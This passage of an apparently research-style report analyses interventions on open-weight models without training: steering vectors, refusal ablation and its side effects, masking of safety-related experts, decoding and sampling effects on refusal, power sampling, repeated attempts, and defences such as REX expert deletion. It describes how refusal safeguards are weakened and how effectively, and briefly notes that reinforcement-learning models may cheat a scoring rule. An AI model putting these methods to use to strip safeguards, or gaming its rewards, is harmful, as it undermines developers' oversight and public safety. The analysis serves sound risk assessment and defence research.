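Cui and Chen offer a possible reason for the general failure. Adding a fixed vector is mathematically the same as changing one set of constants in the model and leaving all the other weights as they were, so it pushes the model the same way whatever the question. This can make a model more cautious or less inclined to flatter, because such tendencies apply to many questions. It is poorly suited to supplying a missing fact about contract law, which the model would need to produce only for some questions.

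A more flexible form of steering can achieve much more. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could reproduce by steering the base model from which its developer had made it. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The team compared nine pairs of models on three sets of mathematics problems and calculated

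recovery = (steered score − base score) ÷ (reasoning model's score − base score)

Recovery averaged about 76% where the reasoning model had learned by reinforcement, that is, from rewards for its own successful attempts. Where it had learned by distillation, imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, the average was only 11%. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, include some of the extremes:

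| Base model | How the reasoning model learned | Base | Steered | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Reinforcement | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distillation | 45.6% | 44.0% | 94.3% | −3% |

On a harder set of problems, recovery for the first pair fell to about 60%.

The method needed far more than a fixed vector, so these results challenge Cui and Chen less than they seem to. The finished reasoning model ran alongside the base model. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, a classifier used the reasoning model's activations to identify what kind of step should come next, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. The software then added the vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations. The team had trained these vectors, and a small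 network that set their strength, on the reasoning model's output. When they substituted random vectors of the same size, the base model did worse than with no steering.

Anyone who has all of this already has the reasoning model and could simply use it. The steered model outperformed the reasoning model in only one of 27 comparisons, by less than one percentage point. The method therefore does not give non-experts an easy way to get a stronger model. Venhoff and colleagues were studying what training teaches, and their work is good evidence that the right steering can bring out latent capabilities in base models.

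Venhoff and colleagues think the two kinds of training differ because reinforcement learning mainly taught their models when to use skills they already had, whereas distillation gave them new ones. If so, steering can replace training that organises existing skills, but not training that adds missing ones. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because their method of finding vectors worked badly for the distilled models. They also tested only mathematics.

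### Side effects

Projection affects every input, so one would expect it to change more than refusal. The most consistent loss in the early studies was on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the five large models that Arditi and colleagues tested, and by 3.0 to 8.3 points when Wollschläger and colleagues applied the same method to seven other models. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this test is a special case, because its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Directions found by optimisation lowered scores less, by 1.8 to 4.4 points, so some of the loss comes from imprecise estimates of the direction and not from removing refusal.

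Models seem to largely keep their general knowledge after refusal is removed. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) gives scores for six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Refusal ablation lowered the largest model's score by 2.1 points and changed the others' scores by less than one point, mostly upwards. Removing a random direction had similarly small effects.

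Ablation may harm long reasoning more than short answers. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) ablated refusal in four reasoning models and found that scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. A model that had solved 80% of the problems would now solve between 56% and 76%. Ablation also removed refusal less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The lower reasoning scores are compatible with the MMLU results, because the MMLU test allowed only four tokens for an answer, enough for a letter but not for any working. A small disturbance that hardly affects the choice of a letter could build up over hundreds of steps. Qwen3 8B appears in both studies, and its MMLU score rose slightly after ablation. A developer who checks an ablated model only with multiple-choice questions may therefore miss a loss of reasoning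 ability.

Steering for other purposes can also reduce a model's general performance. Most of Cui and Chen's vectors had little effect on MMLU scores, but those for flattery and truthfulness lowered them by an average of 21 and 13 points respectively. The losses came mainly from very strong steering, and milder steering reduced them to about nine points.

None of these tests shows whether a model's judgement changes on questions that have no right answer. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, examined this with a task in which skill hardly matters, predicting whether a share price will rise or fall over the coming week. He compared two models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, with refusal-ablated copies of the same models. Each of the four made five predictions a week for each of 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks, for 21,600 decisions in total. Each original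 and its ablated copy read the same briefings and the same debate between imaginary analysts.

The ablated copies were more optimistic than the originals, predicting a rise more often by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 16.0) and 7.4 points for Qwen (5.0 to 9.7). Fafuła had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data. The rising market does not explain the difference, because both versions made predictions about the same market and the gap also appeared in weeks when prices fell. The removal of refusals does not explain it either, because the original models never refused to make a prediction.

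The ablated copies also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. In Qwen, the rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 words. Stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma, a tiny change but statistically distinguishable from zero. These findings are weaker than the one about optimism. Fafuła settled the list of doubt words only after the run, and a registered prediction about very low confidence failed because almost no decisions fell into that range.

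The ablated Gemma was more optimistic, but its predictions were no better. Among the 20 largest companies, its bets gained an average of 0.57% in weeks when the market rose and lost 0.61% in weeks when it fell. The original model's bets averaged close to zero in both cases. Someone who tested the ablated model only in a rising market might have wrongly concluded that ablation had improved its predictions.

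The change in optimism is hard to attribute to chance because the design was paired, but its cause is less certain. One person made both ablated copies using a procedure that is not fully public, so the copies may contain other changes. The study also didn't test a copy with a random direction removed, which would have shown whether any edit of that size makes a model more optimistic. All the decisions came from one task, in Polish, with the model playing one role. A general tendency to be agreeable could produce the same pattern.

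Fafuła also found that one of the copies came with an outdated template for formatting prompts, which garbled the model's instructions. He noticed only because he compared the exact text that each model received, and he then threw out that copy's results and ran it again. Most people who download a modified copy won't make this check. They may get a model that differs from the original in its formatting as well as its weights, and that expresses less doubt about its answers. The missing doubt could matter to non-experts, who often have little except the model's own hedging to show them which answers to distrust. Fafuła didn't test human users, so whether it leads people to make worse decisions is still unknown.

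## Switching off experts in mixture-of-experts models

Many leading open-weight developers now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router decides which parts of the model, called experts, process each token. While activation steering changes a model's running total of activations, expert masking prevents the router from using certain experts. Masking needs no training and can weaken refusal, though apparently much less than refusal ablation does.

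### How the router chooses

Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, write out the calculation. For each token, the router gives every expert a score, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and keeps the few experts with the highest. It then rescales their probabilities into weights:

weight of a kept expert = its probability ÷ total probability of all the kept experts

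layer's contribution = sum of (weight × output) over the kept experts + outputs of any shared experts

Shared experts, which only some models have, process every token whatever the router does.

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router selects two of them. A real expert outputs a long list of numbers, but in this example each expert outputs just one.

| Expert | Probability | Output | Weight normally | Weight with A excluded |
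|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 10 | 0.57 | – |
| B | 0.30 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | −2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer's contribution | | | 7.0 | 1.0 |

Excluding A replaces it with C, which the router had not selected, and gives B more weight. This changes the layer's output, which feeds into later layers, so their routers may also select different experts. If C had learned much the same things as A, the model might behave almost as before.

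Real models have far more experts. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 in each of its 48 layers, or 6,144 in all. It uses eight experts per layer for each token, so only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters are active for any one token.

### What masking does to refusal

In *SAFEX* (2025), researchers at Shenzhen University and ByteDance asked whether refusal depends on particular experts. They looked for one group of experts that helps a model recognise harmful content and another that helps it refuse. They then masked the refusal group in four models and measured how often each still refused harmful requests.

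| Model | Routed experts | Masked | Refusal, before → after | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 12 | 93.6% → 71.6% | 22.0 | 23.5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 1,440 | 5 | 87.4% → 65.0% | 22.4 | 25.6% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 1,728 | 5 | 85.2% → 64.4% | 20.8 | 24.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 2 | 70.8% → 51.2% | 19.6 | 27.7% |

The study's summary describes the first result as a 22% drop, meaning 22 percentage points. Switching off 0.2% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts raised the share of requests it did not refuse from 6.4% to 28.4%, more than fourfold. Refusal therefore depends quite heavily on a few experts, but the model still refuses most requests without them, so refusal isn't located strictly in those experts.

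Some of the fall in refusals may also come from general disruption to the model. The published results include no comparison with switching off the same number of randomly chosen experts, and Wang and colleagues found in a different experiment that random changes to routing often made reasoning models less accurate. *SAFEX* counted only refusals, so its figures don't show whether the extra answers were any good.

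Refusal ablation is much more thorough than masking experts. The ablated Llama 8B that Dombrowski and colleagues tested complied with 98% of biology requests. The comparison is rough because both the kind of model and the requests were different, but the gap is very large. This may be because masking changes less of the model's computation. When an expert is masked, the router replaces it with the next best. Attention, shared experts and thousands of other experts may also contribute to refusal, and masking leaves their contributions alone, whereas ablation removes the refusal direction from everything that any part of the model adds. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *SEAL*. They found safety-related neurons (individual units inside an expert) in the shared experts of four models, at 63–89% of the density in the routed experts.

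More elaborate changes to routing can have larger effects. In *MASCing*, te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) favoured some experts and disfavoured others in seven models. On average, this raised the share of jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation that the models withstood from 52.5% to 83.9%, and the share of political questions on which they took no side from 31.8% to 75.4%. The method could also make models more permissive. Compliance with requests for adult content rose from 52.6% to 82.0%, while the share of unrelated harmful requests that drew harmful answers changed by at most 3.4%. Different kinds of refusal may therefore depend on partly different experts.

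### Does re-routing make a model more capable?

All of those results concern whether models refuse requests. Several teams have also adjusted routing on ordinary tests that models do not refuse, to find out whether better routing makes models more skilled.

In *C3PO*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) reported the largest gains. For each test question, they found similar questions that the model had answered correctly and adjusted how much weight each expert got to suit those. They estimated that ideal routing would raise the small model OLMoE from 69.9% to 85.2% on six multiple-choice tests. However, they calculated this ceiling by using the correct answers to adjust the routing, which could push a model towards the right option even if it didn't know the subject.

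Su, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, adjusted the routing without reference questions, so that the model better predicted the text already in its context. They repeated this as the reply grew. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, worked out good routes for a set of reference questions, stored those routes and reused them on similar inputs. They also fine-tuned the same models on the same questions, which makes their study the most useful comparison here.

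| Study | Model | Unchanged | Worked examples in the prompt | Re-routed | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | OLMoE | 69.9 | 73.7 | 79.2 | – |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeekMoE | 66.4 | 69.5 | 74.4 | – |
| Su and colleagues | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 50.9 | 49.3 | 53.6 | – |
| Su and colleagues | OLMoE | 33.6 | 32.7 | 36.1 | – |
| Su and colleagues | Qwen1.5-MoE | 41.8 | 42.7 | 43.7 | – |
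| Lyu and colleagues | OLMoE | 26.8 | 20.3 | 27.5 | 27.3 |
| Lyu and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 43.3 | 38.6 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | 52.9 | 54.4 | 53.7 | 56.4 |

These are average accuracies in per cent. The studies used different tests, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

Other tests have not matched the gains of eight or nine points. Su and colleagues tried *C3PO* on their own three models, with 100 reference questions per test, and two of the three scored lower than they did unchanged. This was not an exact replication, because the tests required written answers and working programs, but Su and colleagues' own method gained only two to three points, and Lyu and colleagues' method gained less than one.

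Lyu and colleagues describe re-routing as competitive with fine-tuning. That description is fair for the two weaker models, where fine-tuning gained less than 0.6 points. But on Qwen3-30B, fine-tuning gained 3.5 points and re-routing gained 0.7. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals, gained 1.5 points.

These methods only loosely count as no-training interventions, because all three teams used the kind of calculation that training uses to work out which way to adjust a number. The same is true of the search for refusal directions by optimisation.

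*When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) helps explain why the apparent potential is so hard to use. It found that, in four models, the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning usually have better routes that need no extra compute, but the router does not select them. The researchers scored each route by the probability it gave to the next token of a solution they already knew to be correct, which somebody with a new problem would not have. Training only the last router a little further shifted results on competition mathematics, so some of the missing skill does seem to be a latent capability, but bringing it out this way takes training.

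A person can also change how many experts run for each token. Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Experts Search* that this hardly affected overall accuracy but did affect which problems a model solved. They therefore varied this number across 32 attempts at each problem and had a separate model grade the steps. Qwen3-30B scored 0.8 points higher on one set of mathematics problems than it did with the best of 32 ordinary attempts, but 1.5 points lower on one set of programming problems.

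Re-routing has been more successful at saving time. Reasoning models often find an answer early and then check it repeatedly. Wang and colleagues suppressed experts associated with planning in four models, which made the models more likely to finish than to start another round of checking. Across 16 combinations of model and test, the models produced a median of 30.4% fewer tokens, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. On a hard mathematics competition, accuracy rose by two to three points in three of the four models. But the team concludes that the method reduces computation without making reasoning better, because boosting chosen experts did not reliably improve accuracy. On a slow home computer, shorter replies may be the most noticeable benefit of any method in this section.

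### Safety training in experts that always run

Developers can use the same structure to defend a model. A mask on the router cannot exclude shared experts, so Meng and colleagues trained a small add-on for them, at most 0.25% of each model's parameters, to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. They then measured compliance with harmful requests in the original models and the models with the add-on, including after switching off safety-related neurons or fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples.

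| Model | Compliance, unaltered | Compliance, neurons switched off | Compliance, fine-tuned | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 → 15.6 | 26.3 → 17.7 | 86.9 → 74.3 | 49.9 → 49.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 61.3 → 8.5 | 73.7 → 18.2 | 94.1 → 86.5 | 43.9 → 43.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 → 2.4 | 40.8 → 21.5 | 77.8 → 48.9 | 61.5 → 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 5.8 → 1.1 | 7.5 → 13.6 | 53.2 → 47.1 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

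(Each cell gives the original model's percentage, then the protected model's.)

The protection reduces general ability only slightly and helps considerably on three of the models. But with neurons missing, the protected Qwen3.5 complied nearly twice as often as the unprotected version. Its shared expert is only about a tenth as wide as that of Qwen1.5-MoE, and the team suspects that most of Qwen3.5's safety behaviour depends on the routed experts. Fine-tuning still undid much of the protection in every model.

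Meng and colleagues switched off individual neurons rather than whole experts, so the defence has not been tested against the change that *SAFEX* describes. They also did not try refusal ablation. There is little reason to expect the defence to resist it much, because ablation also applies to the output of shared experts.

### Hazardous knowledge in experts that stay behind

A developer can remove hazardous knowledge from a model instead of relying on the model to refuse. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) present REX, a method for doing this after pretraining. They add eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer and continue training. Text on a hazardous subject updates only the new experts, general text updates only the old ones, and the router learns to send each kind of token to the matching group. The developer then deletes the new experts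 and runs a short round of "unlearning", which is training that disrupts the remaining hazardous knowledge. Authorised users can keep the full version.

The team tested three models on the biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Biology, original | New experts deleted | Unlearning step added | Then fine-tuned on general data | MMLU, original → after unlearning |
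|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 63.0 | 82.4 → 77.2 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 64.6 | 85.0 → 81.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 55.7 | 74.3 → 68.7 |

Deleting the experts removes less than half of the biology knowledge above chance, and the unlearning step removes much of the rest. Qwen3.5 loses 5.2 points on MMLU relative to the original model, and more than half of the losses are in biology and health subjects. The team reports a change of less than three points in its summary, but that figure compares the model with and without its new experts. For cybersecurity, scores fell from 51–59% to 26–29% and MMLU fell by at most 2.4 points, though Gemma's score in school mathematics dropped from 71.4 to 53.6.

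Jin and colleagues emphasise that the removal lasts. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions, their Qwen3.5 scored only 42.8% in biology, while the score with the best competing method rose from 44.1% back up to 78.3%. But to get the 42.8%, they put the hazardous experts back, fine-tuned the full model and deleted those experts again, which only the developer can do. Somebody who downloads the public version has to fine-tune it without those experts, and when the team tested that case, the score rose to 63.0%, as shown in the table. The fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so a person who deliberately trained the model on biology might raise the score further.

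REX looks considerably stronger against changes that involve no training. A person can't route tokens to experts that are missing from the download, and removing refusal could raise the public Qwen3.5's effective dangerous capability in biology to only about 0.32, not far above chance.

### Can a non-expert use masking?

Hardly anyone without programming skills could mask experts unaided. The relevant experts differ from model to model, so someone has to find them again for each model. Te Lintelo and colleagues did this by training a small helper model, which took under five minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. They then applied the result with their own code inside the routing layers. The computer also has to hold every expert in memory, including the many that any given token doesn't use.

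A person with the necessary skill could spare others this work by permanently deleting experts and sharing the modified copy. Jin and colleagues compared deletion with masking and found that the scores agreed to within the margin of error. But a model masked as in *SAFEX* still refuses about three quarters of what it refused before. Anyone who wants a model that does not refuse would have little use for such a copy if a refusal-ablated version of the same model were available.

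## Changing how the model chooses its words

Moving the "temperature" slider in a chat program is a decoding change. Such changes can make answers considerably more accurate, which steering and expert masking rarely do. Non-experts can use many of them without help.

### From scores to words

Software converts the model's scores for the next token into probabilities with this formula:

probability of a token = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all tokens

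Here e is about 2.718 and T is the temperature. Suppose that only three tokens can follow "The kettle is".

| Token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| on | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| empty | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Halving the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely and nearly eliminates "empty". Temperatures above 1 have the opposite effect. As T approaches zero, the program always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A program can also apply a cut-off, for instance by keeping only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. At T = 1 this removes "empty", and rescaling the remaining probabilities raises "hot" to 0.731 and "on" to 0.269. The program then draws one of the remaining tokens at random.

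Small changes in these probabilities can matter a great deal in a long answer. If each of 200 steps has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, only 13% of answers avoid such an error. Reducing the chance to 0.2% per step raises that share to 67%.

### The effect on refusal

A refusal is also a sequence of drawn tokens, so more randomness makes a reply more likely to start some other way. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that changing the sampling settings could substantially weaken refusal in the open-weight models of the time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to safety training that mostly affected the first few tokens of a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that newer training methods can extend the effect further into the reply.

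More recent measurements show a smaller effect. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that four models responded less consistently to the same harmful request as randomness increased, but that overall compliance stayed low. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open-weight models with very random sampling. On average, the models still refused 91.9% of the requests they refused under greedy decoding. Drawing several replies to one request, however, raised the chance that at least one would not be a refusal. The team's defence, which first checks whether the model would refuse without randomness, raised the figure to 98.3%. But this defence runs in the software around the model, so people who run their own copy can leave it out. They also have little reason to rely on random sampling, since refusal ablation removes far more refusals without making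 the text more erratic.

### Favouring whole answers that the model finds likely

Lowering the temperature shifts each choice toward the more probable options, regardless of the answers they lead to. Suppose a model can begin an answer in two ways. Opening A leads to one complete answer, with a probability of 0.40. Opening B leads to three, with a probability of 0.20 each, or 0.60 in total. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each choice and rescales them to add up to 1. Before rescaling, A gets 0.40² = 0.16 and B gets 0.60² = 0.36, so the program chooses B 69% of the time. If the program squares the probabilities of complete answers instead, A still gets 0.16 but B gets only 3 × 0.20² = 0.12, so the program chooses A 57% of the time.

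This second approach is called power sampling. Exact power sampling would require considering every possible answer, so *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses an approximation. A program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the version to which the model gives a higher probability. The paper compares the results with those of reinforcement learning. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later re-examined the method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems used in all three papers.

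| Study | Model | T = 1 | Lower temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Karan and Du | Qwen2.5 7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Karan and Du | Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Talwar and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 39.0 | 63.1 | 70.6 | – |
| Talwar and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.1 | 75.4 | 76.9 | – |
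| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | – | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | – | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |

The first row shows a gain of 25 points without training, almost as much as reinforcement learning achieved. Lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, accounted for 19.4 of those points. Power sampling added another 5.8 but generated nearly nine times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues found gains of only two to four points, largely because their baseline already used a lowered temperature.

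Karan and Du's sampling method also beat reinforcement learning on short programming problems, by 62.2% to 56.1% with Qwen2.5 7B. This comparison favours sampling, because the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning also lowered Phi's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

The extra time required has since fallen. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) cut the waiting time more than tenfold and still matched or beat reinforcement learning in several settings. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version up to 17.6 times faster than the original method.

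An even simpler method may do almost as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 answers at a low temperature and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. With the base Qwen model, this scored 67.2%, against 70.6% for power sampling. With the Instruct version, it scored 77.0%, against 76.9%. They concluded that the benefit comes from picking answers that the model finds likely, and that the existing programs do not really achieve the mathematical target. Matching the target more closely may make answers worse. When they trained the base model to do so, its answers became uselessly short, because every additional token lowers the total probability of a text.

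The Instruct row matters most for ordinary users, who usually download a model its developer has already trained to follow instructions. In that row, power sampling added 3.8 points in total, of which 2.3 came from lowering the temperature.

The limits of power sampling are clearer on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues also used problems from the AIME, a demanding mathematics competition for American school students. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 of these problems, while power sampling brought no consistent improvement. On the 2025 problems, power sampling raised accuracy from 9.6% to 13.8%, but greedy decoding reached 13.3%. Power sampling also increased the share of replies without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

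Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the trained model's advantage. Forcing the base model to begin with the trained model's usual first word recovered 35% of the gain. Using the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5%. The base model could therefore write nearly all of a better solution itself, but it needed the trained model to choose a few tokens. Like Venhoff and colleagues' steering method, this approach requires running the trained model as well.

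### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A person can also let the model write more before it answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much this helps. They gave six hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly.

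| Test | Subject | Token limit, usual → extended | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The models may have failed to improve in medicine because they lacked knowledge that more reasoning could not supply, but the grading or the software around the models could also be the cause. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam took up to 78 times as many tokens as usual. A home computer that writes 20 tokens a second would need almost 14 hours to write a million tokens.

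*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a similar contrast in security tasks. Success on Cybench, a set of offensive security exercises, rose with the money and tokens used on each task, but using more did not meaningfully improve results on a defensive benchmark.

Instead of extending one attempt, a person can make several separate ones. If each attempt has a chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

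1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this gives 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89, so a model that is right one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer in ten attempts.

The formula applies to a single problem, so using a model's average score across many problems as p can be very misleading. Suppose a model has a 40% chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving the rest. Its average score is also 0.2, but ten attempts per problem will solve just under half of the test, and further attempts will hardly help.

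Real models fall between these cases. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open-weight DeepSeek model try to fix bugs in real software. It solved 15.9% of the problems in one attempt and 56% in at least one of 250 attempts. If every problem had been equally difficult, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. On programming contest problems, the small Gemma 2B model went from solving 0.02% in one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts, while models from the older Pythia family still solved none.

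Repeated attempts can still be cheaper than one attempt with a stronger model. At 2024 prices, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6% of the software problems. One attempt per problem with GPT-4o cost $39 in total and solved 24.0%.

### Recognising the right answer

Ten attempts are useful only if somebody can tell which one is right. In the software experiment, automatic tests did this. Brown and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems. As the number of attempts per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best practical methods for selecting an answer, such as choosing the most common one, improved only from 40.5% to 41.4% correct.

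Even a fairly good check limits what repetition can achieve. Suppose a person keeps asking until an answer passes a check that accepts every right answer but also a share f of wrong ones. Then

chance that the accepted answer is right = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

For p = 0.2, the results are:

| Share of wrong answers that pass (f) | Chance that the accepted answer is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 |
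| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so more computing cannot raise these limits. Someone who finds every answer convincing (the last row) gains nothing from trying again. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same kind of limit in programming, where the available tests miss some faults. They also found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

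McFadyen and colleagues' results also show how much the benefit of repeated attempts depends on recognizing a correct answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points without that feedback. Even the smaller figure overstates the practical gain, because the main analysis counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was right, and a user would still have to pick out the right one. When the team counted only the first or last submission, success fell on most tests, and most sharply in medicine, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

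Other models can do some of the checking. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer difficult multiple-choice science questions 100 times each. The first answer was right 42.9% of the time and the most common answer 47.4%. Combining the verdicts of up to 33 other models raised this to 72.1%, close to the 81.0% that a perfect checker would have achieved. (That last figure is a poor guide to knowledge, since somebody guessing among four options would choose the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.)

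The team achieved the large gain by using a great deal of extra computing and calibrating the system on some questions with known answers. They later trained a small checker that kept nearly all of the accuracy and added less than 1% to the computing needed to generate the answers. However, they trained it on questions from the same collection, so it might do worse on a different kind of problem. The user would also still need to generate 100 answers with a 70-billion-parameter model.

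Non-experts do best when they can test an answer without understanding it. They can run a program to see whether it does what they wanted, though it may still contain faults they did not think to test for. They cannot easily test a medical explanation or a long argument about chemistry. If the answers are short enough to compare, they could take a majority vote, but the result is wrong when the model makes the same mistake often. A correct final answer also does not always mean that the method was sound. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that some solutions passed an automatic check of the answer but failed when people read them. Sampling more solutions did not remove the problem, which was worse on harder tests.

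### Gains that need no tampering

Most of these methods are ordinary product features. Many programs let the user set the temperature, ask for more reasoning or generate another reply. McFadyen and colleagues, who had no access to their models' weights, set the reasoning effort to a high level and used simple software to request further attempts. Power sampling is the main exception because it needs the model's token probabilities and special code. It added little for the instruction-tuned model that Talwar and colleagues tested.

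Open weights therefore help here only by letting a person run as many attempts as their computer can manage without paying for each one. The same methods also work on a fine-tuned model or one that has lost its refusals. For a developer, these methods mainly affect the accuracy term in effective dangerous capability. A single-token test like the one Dombrowski and colleagues used may considerably understate what a model can achieve on problems that reward longer work and have answers a user can check.

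## What fine-tuning adds that no-training interventions do not

Refusal ablation can stop a model from refusing, and better decoding can draw out more of the knowledge already in its weights, but neither adds knowledge. Fine-tuning can, so in principle it should have a larger effect. In practice, much of its measured effect has come from removing refusals, which people can do without training.

### What training can change

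Besides making a model willing to discuss the hobbyist's old door lock, training could help it more reliably use what it already knows about locks. It could also teach the model about a lock that was not in its original training data, or teach it to look the lock up with a search tool.

Of the interventions considered here, only training can put missing knowledge into the weights. But a user can also supply knowledge in the prompt, for example by pasting in a page of the lock's manual. Training matters most for knowledge that is too extensive for a prompt or that nobody has written down in a convenient form.

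A test score alone rarely shows which of these changes took place. Fine-tuning helped David and Gervais's small models with legitimate security tasks far more than removing refusal did, so greater willingness can't explain most of the gain. The models may have learned new skills or only begun to use skills they already had.

### Full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation and reinforcement learning

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight so that the model gives a higher probability to a set of example answers. The computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight while it works out the adjustments, so training a model takes much more memory than running it.

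Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on for some of the model's tables of weights:

new table = original table + B × A

B is a tall, thin table and A is a short, wide one. If the original table is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, they have 16,000 numbers in total, so training adjusts 1.6% as many numbers as the original table contains. The person can share the add-on by itself or merge it into the weights and share a complete model.

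Both methods usually use examples of good answers. A handful may be enough to change a general tendency such as refusal, but teaching the model a subject requires material that covers it.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, needs tasks and a way to score the attempts. It can change all the weights or train only a low-rank add-on. The model can become better than anyone's demonstrations, but it has to succeed sometimes. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a batch of 16 attempts will include a success only 1.6% of the time (1 − 0.999^16), and most of the computing is wasted. Somebody also has to build an environment for the attempts and a scoring rule that the model can't satisfy by cheating. Reinforcement learning therefore usually takes the most skill and computing of the three.

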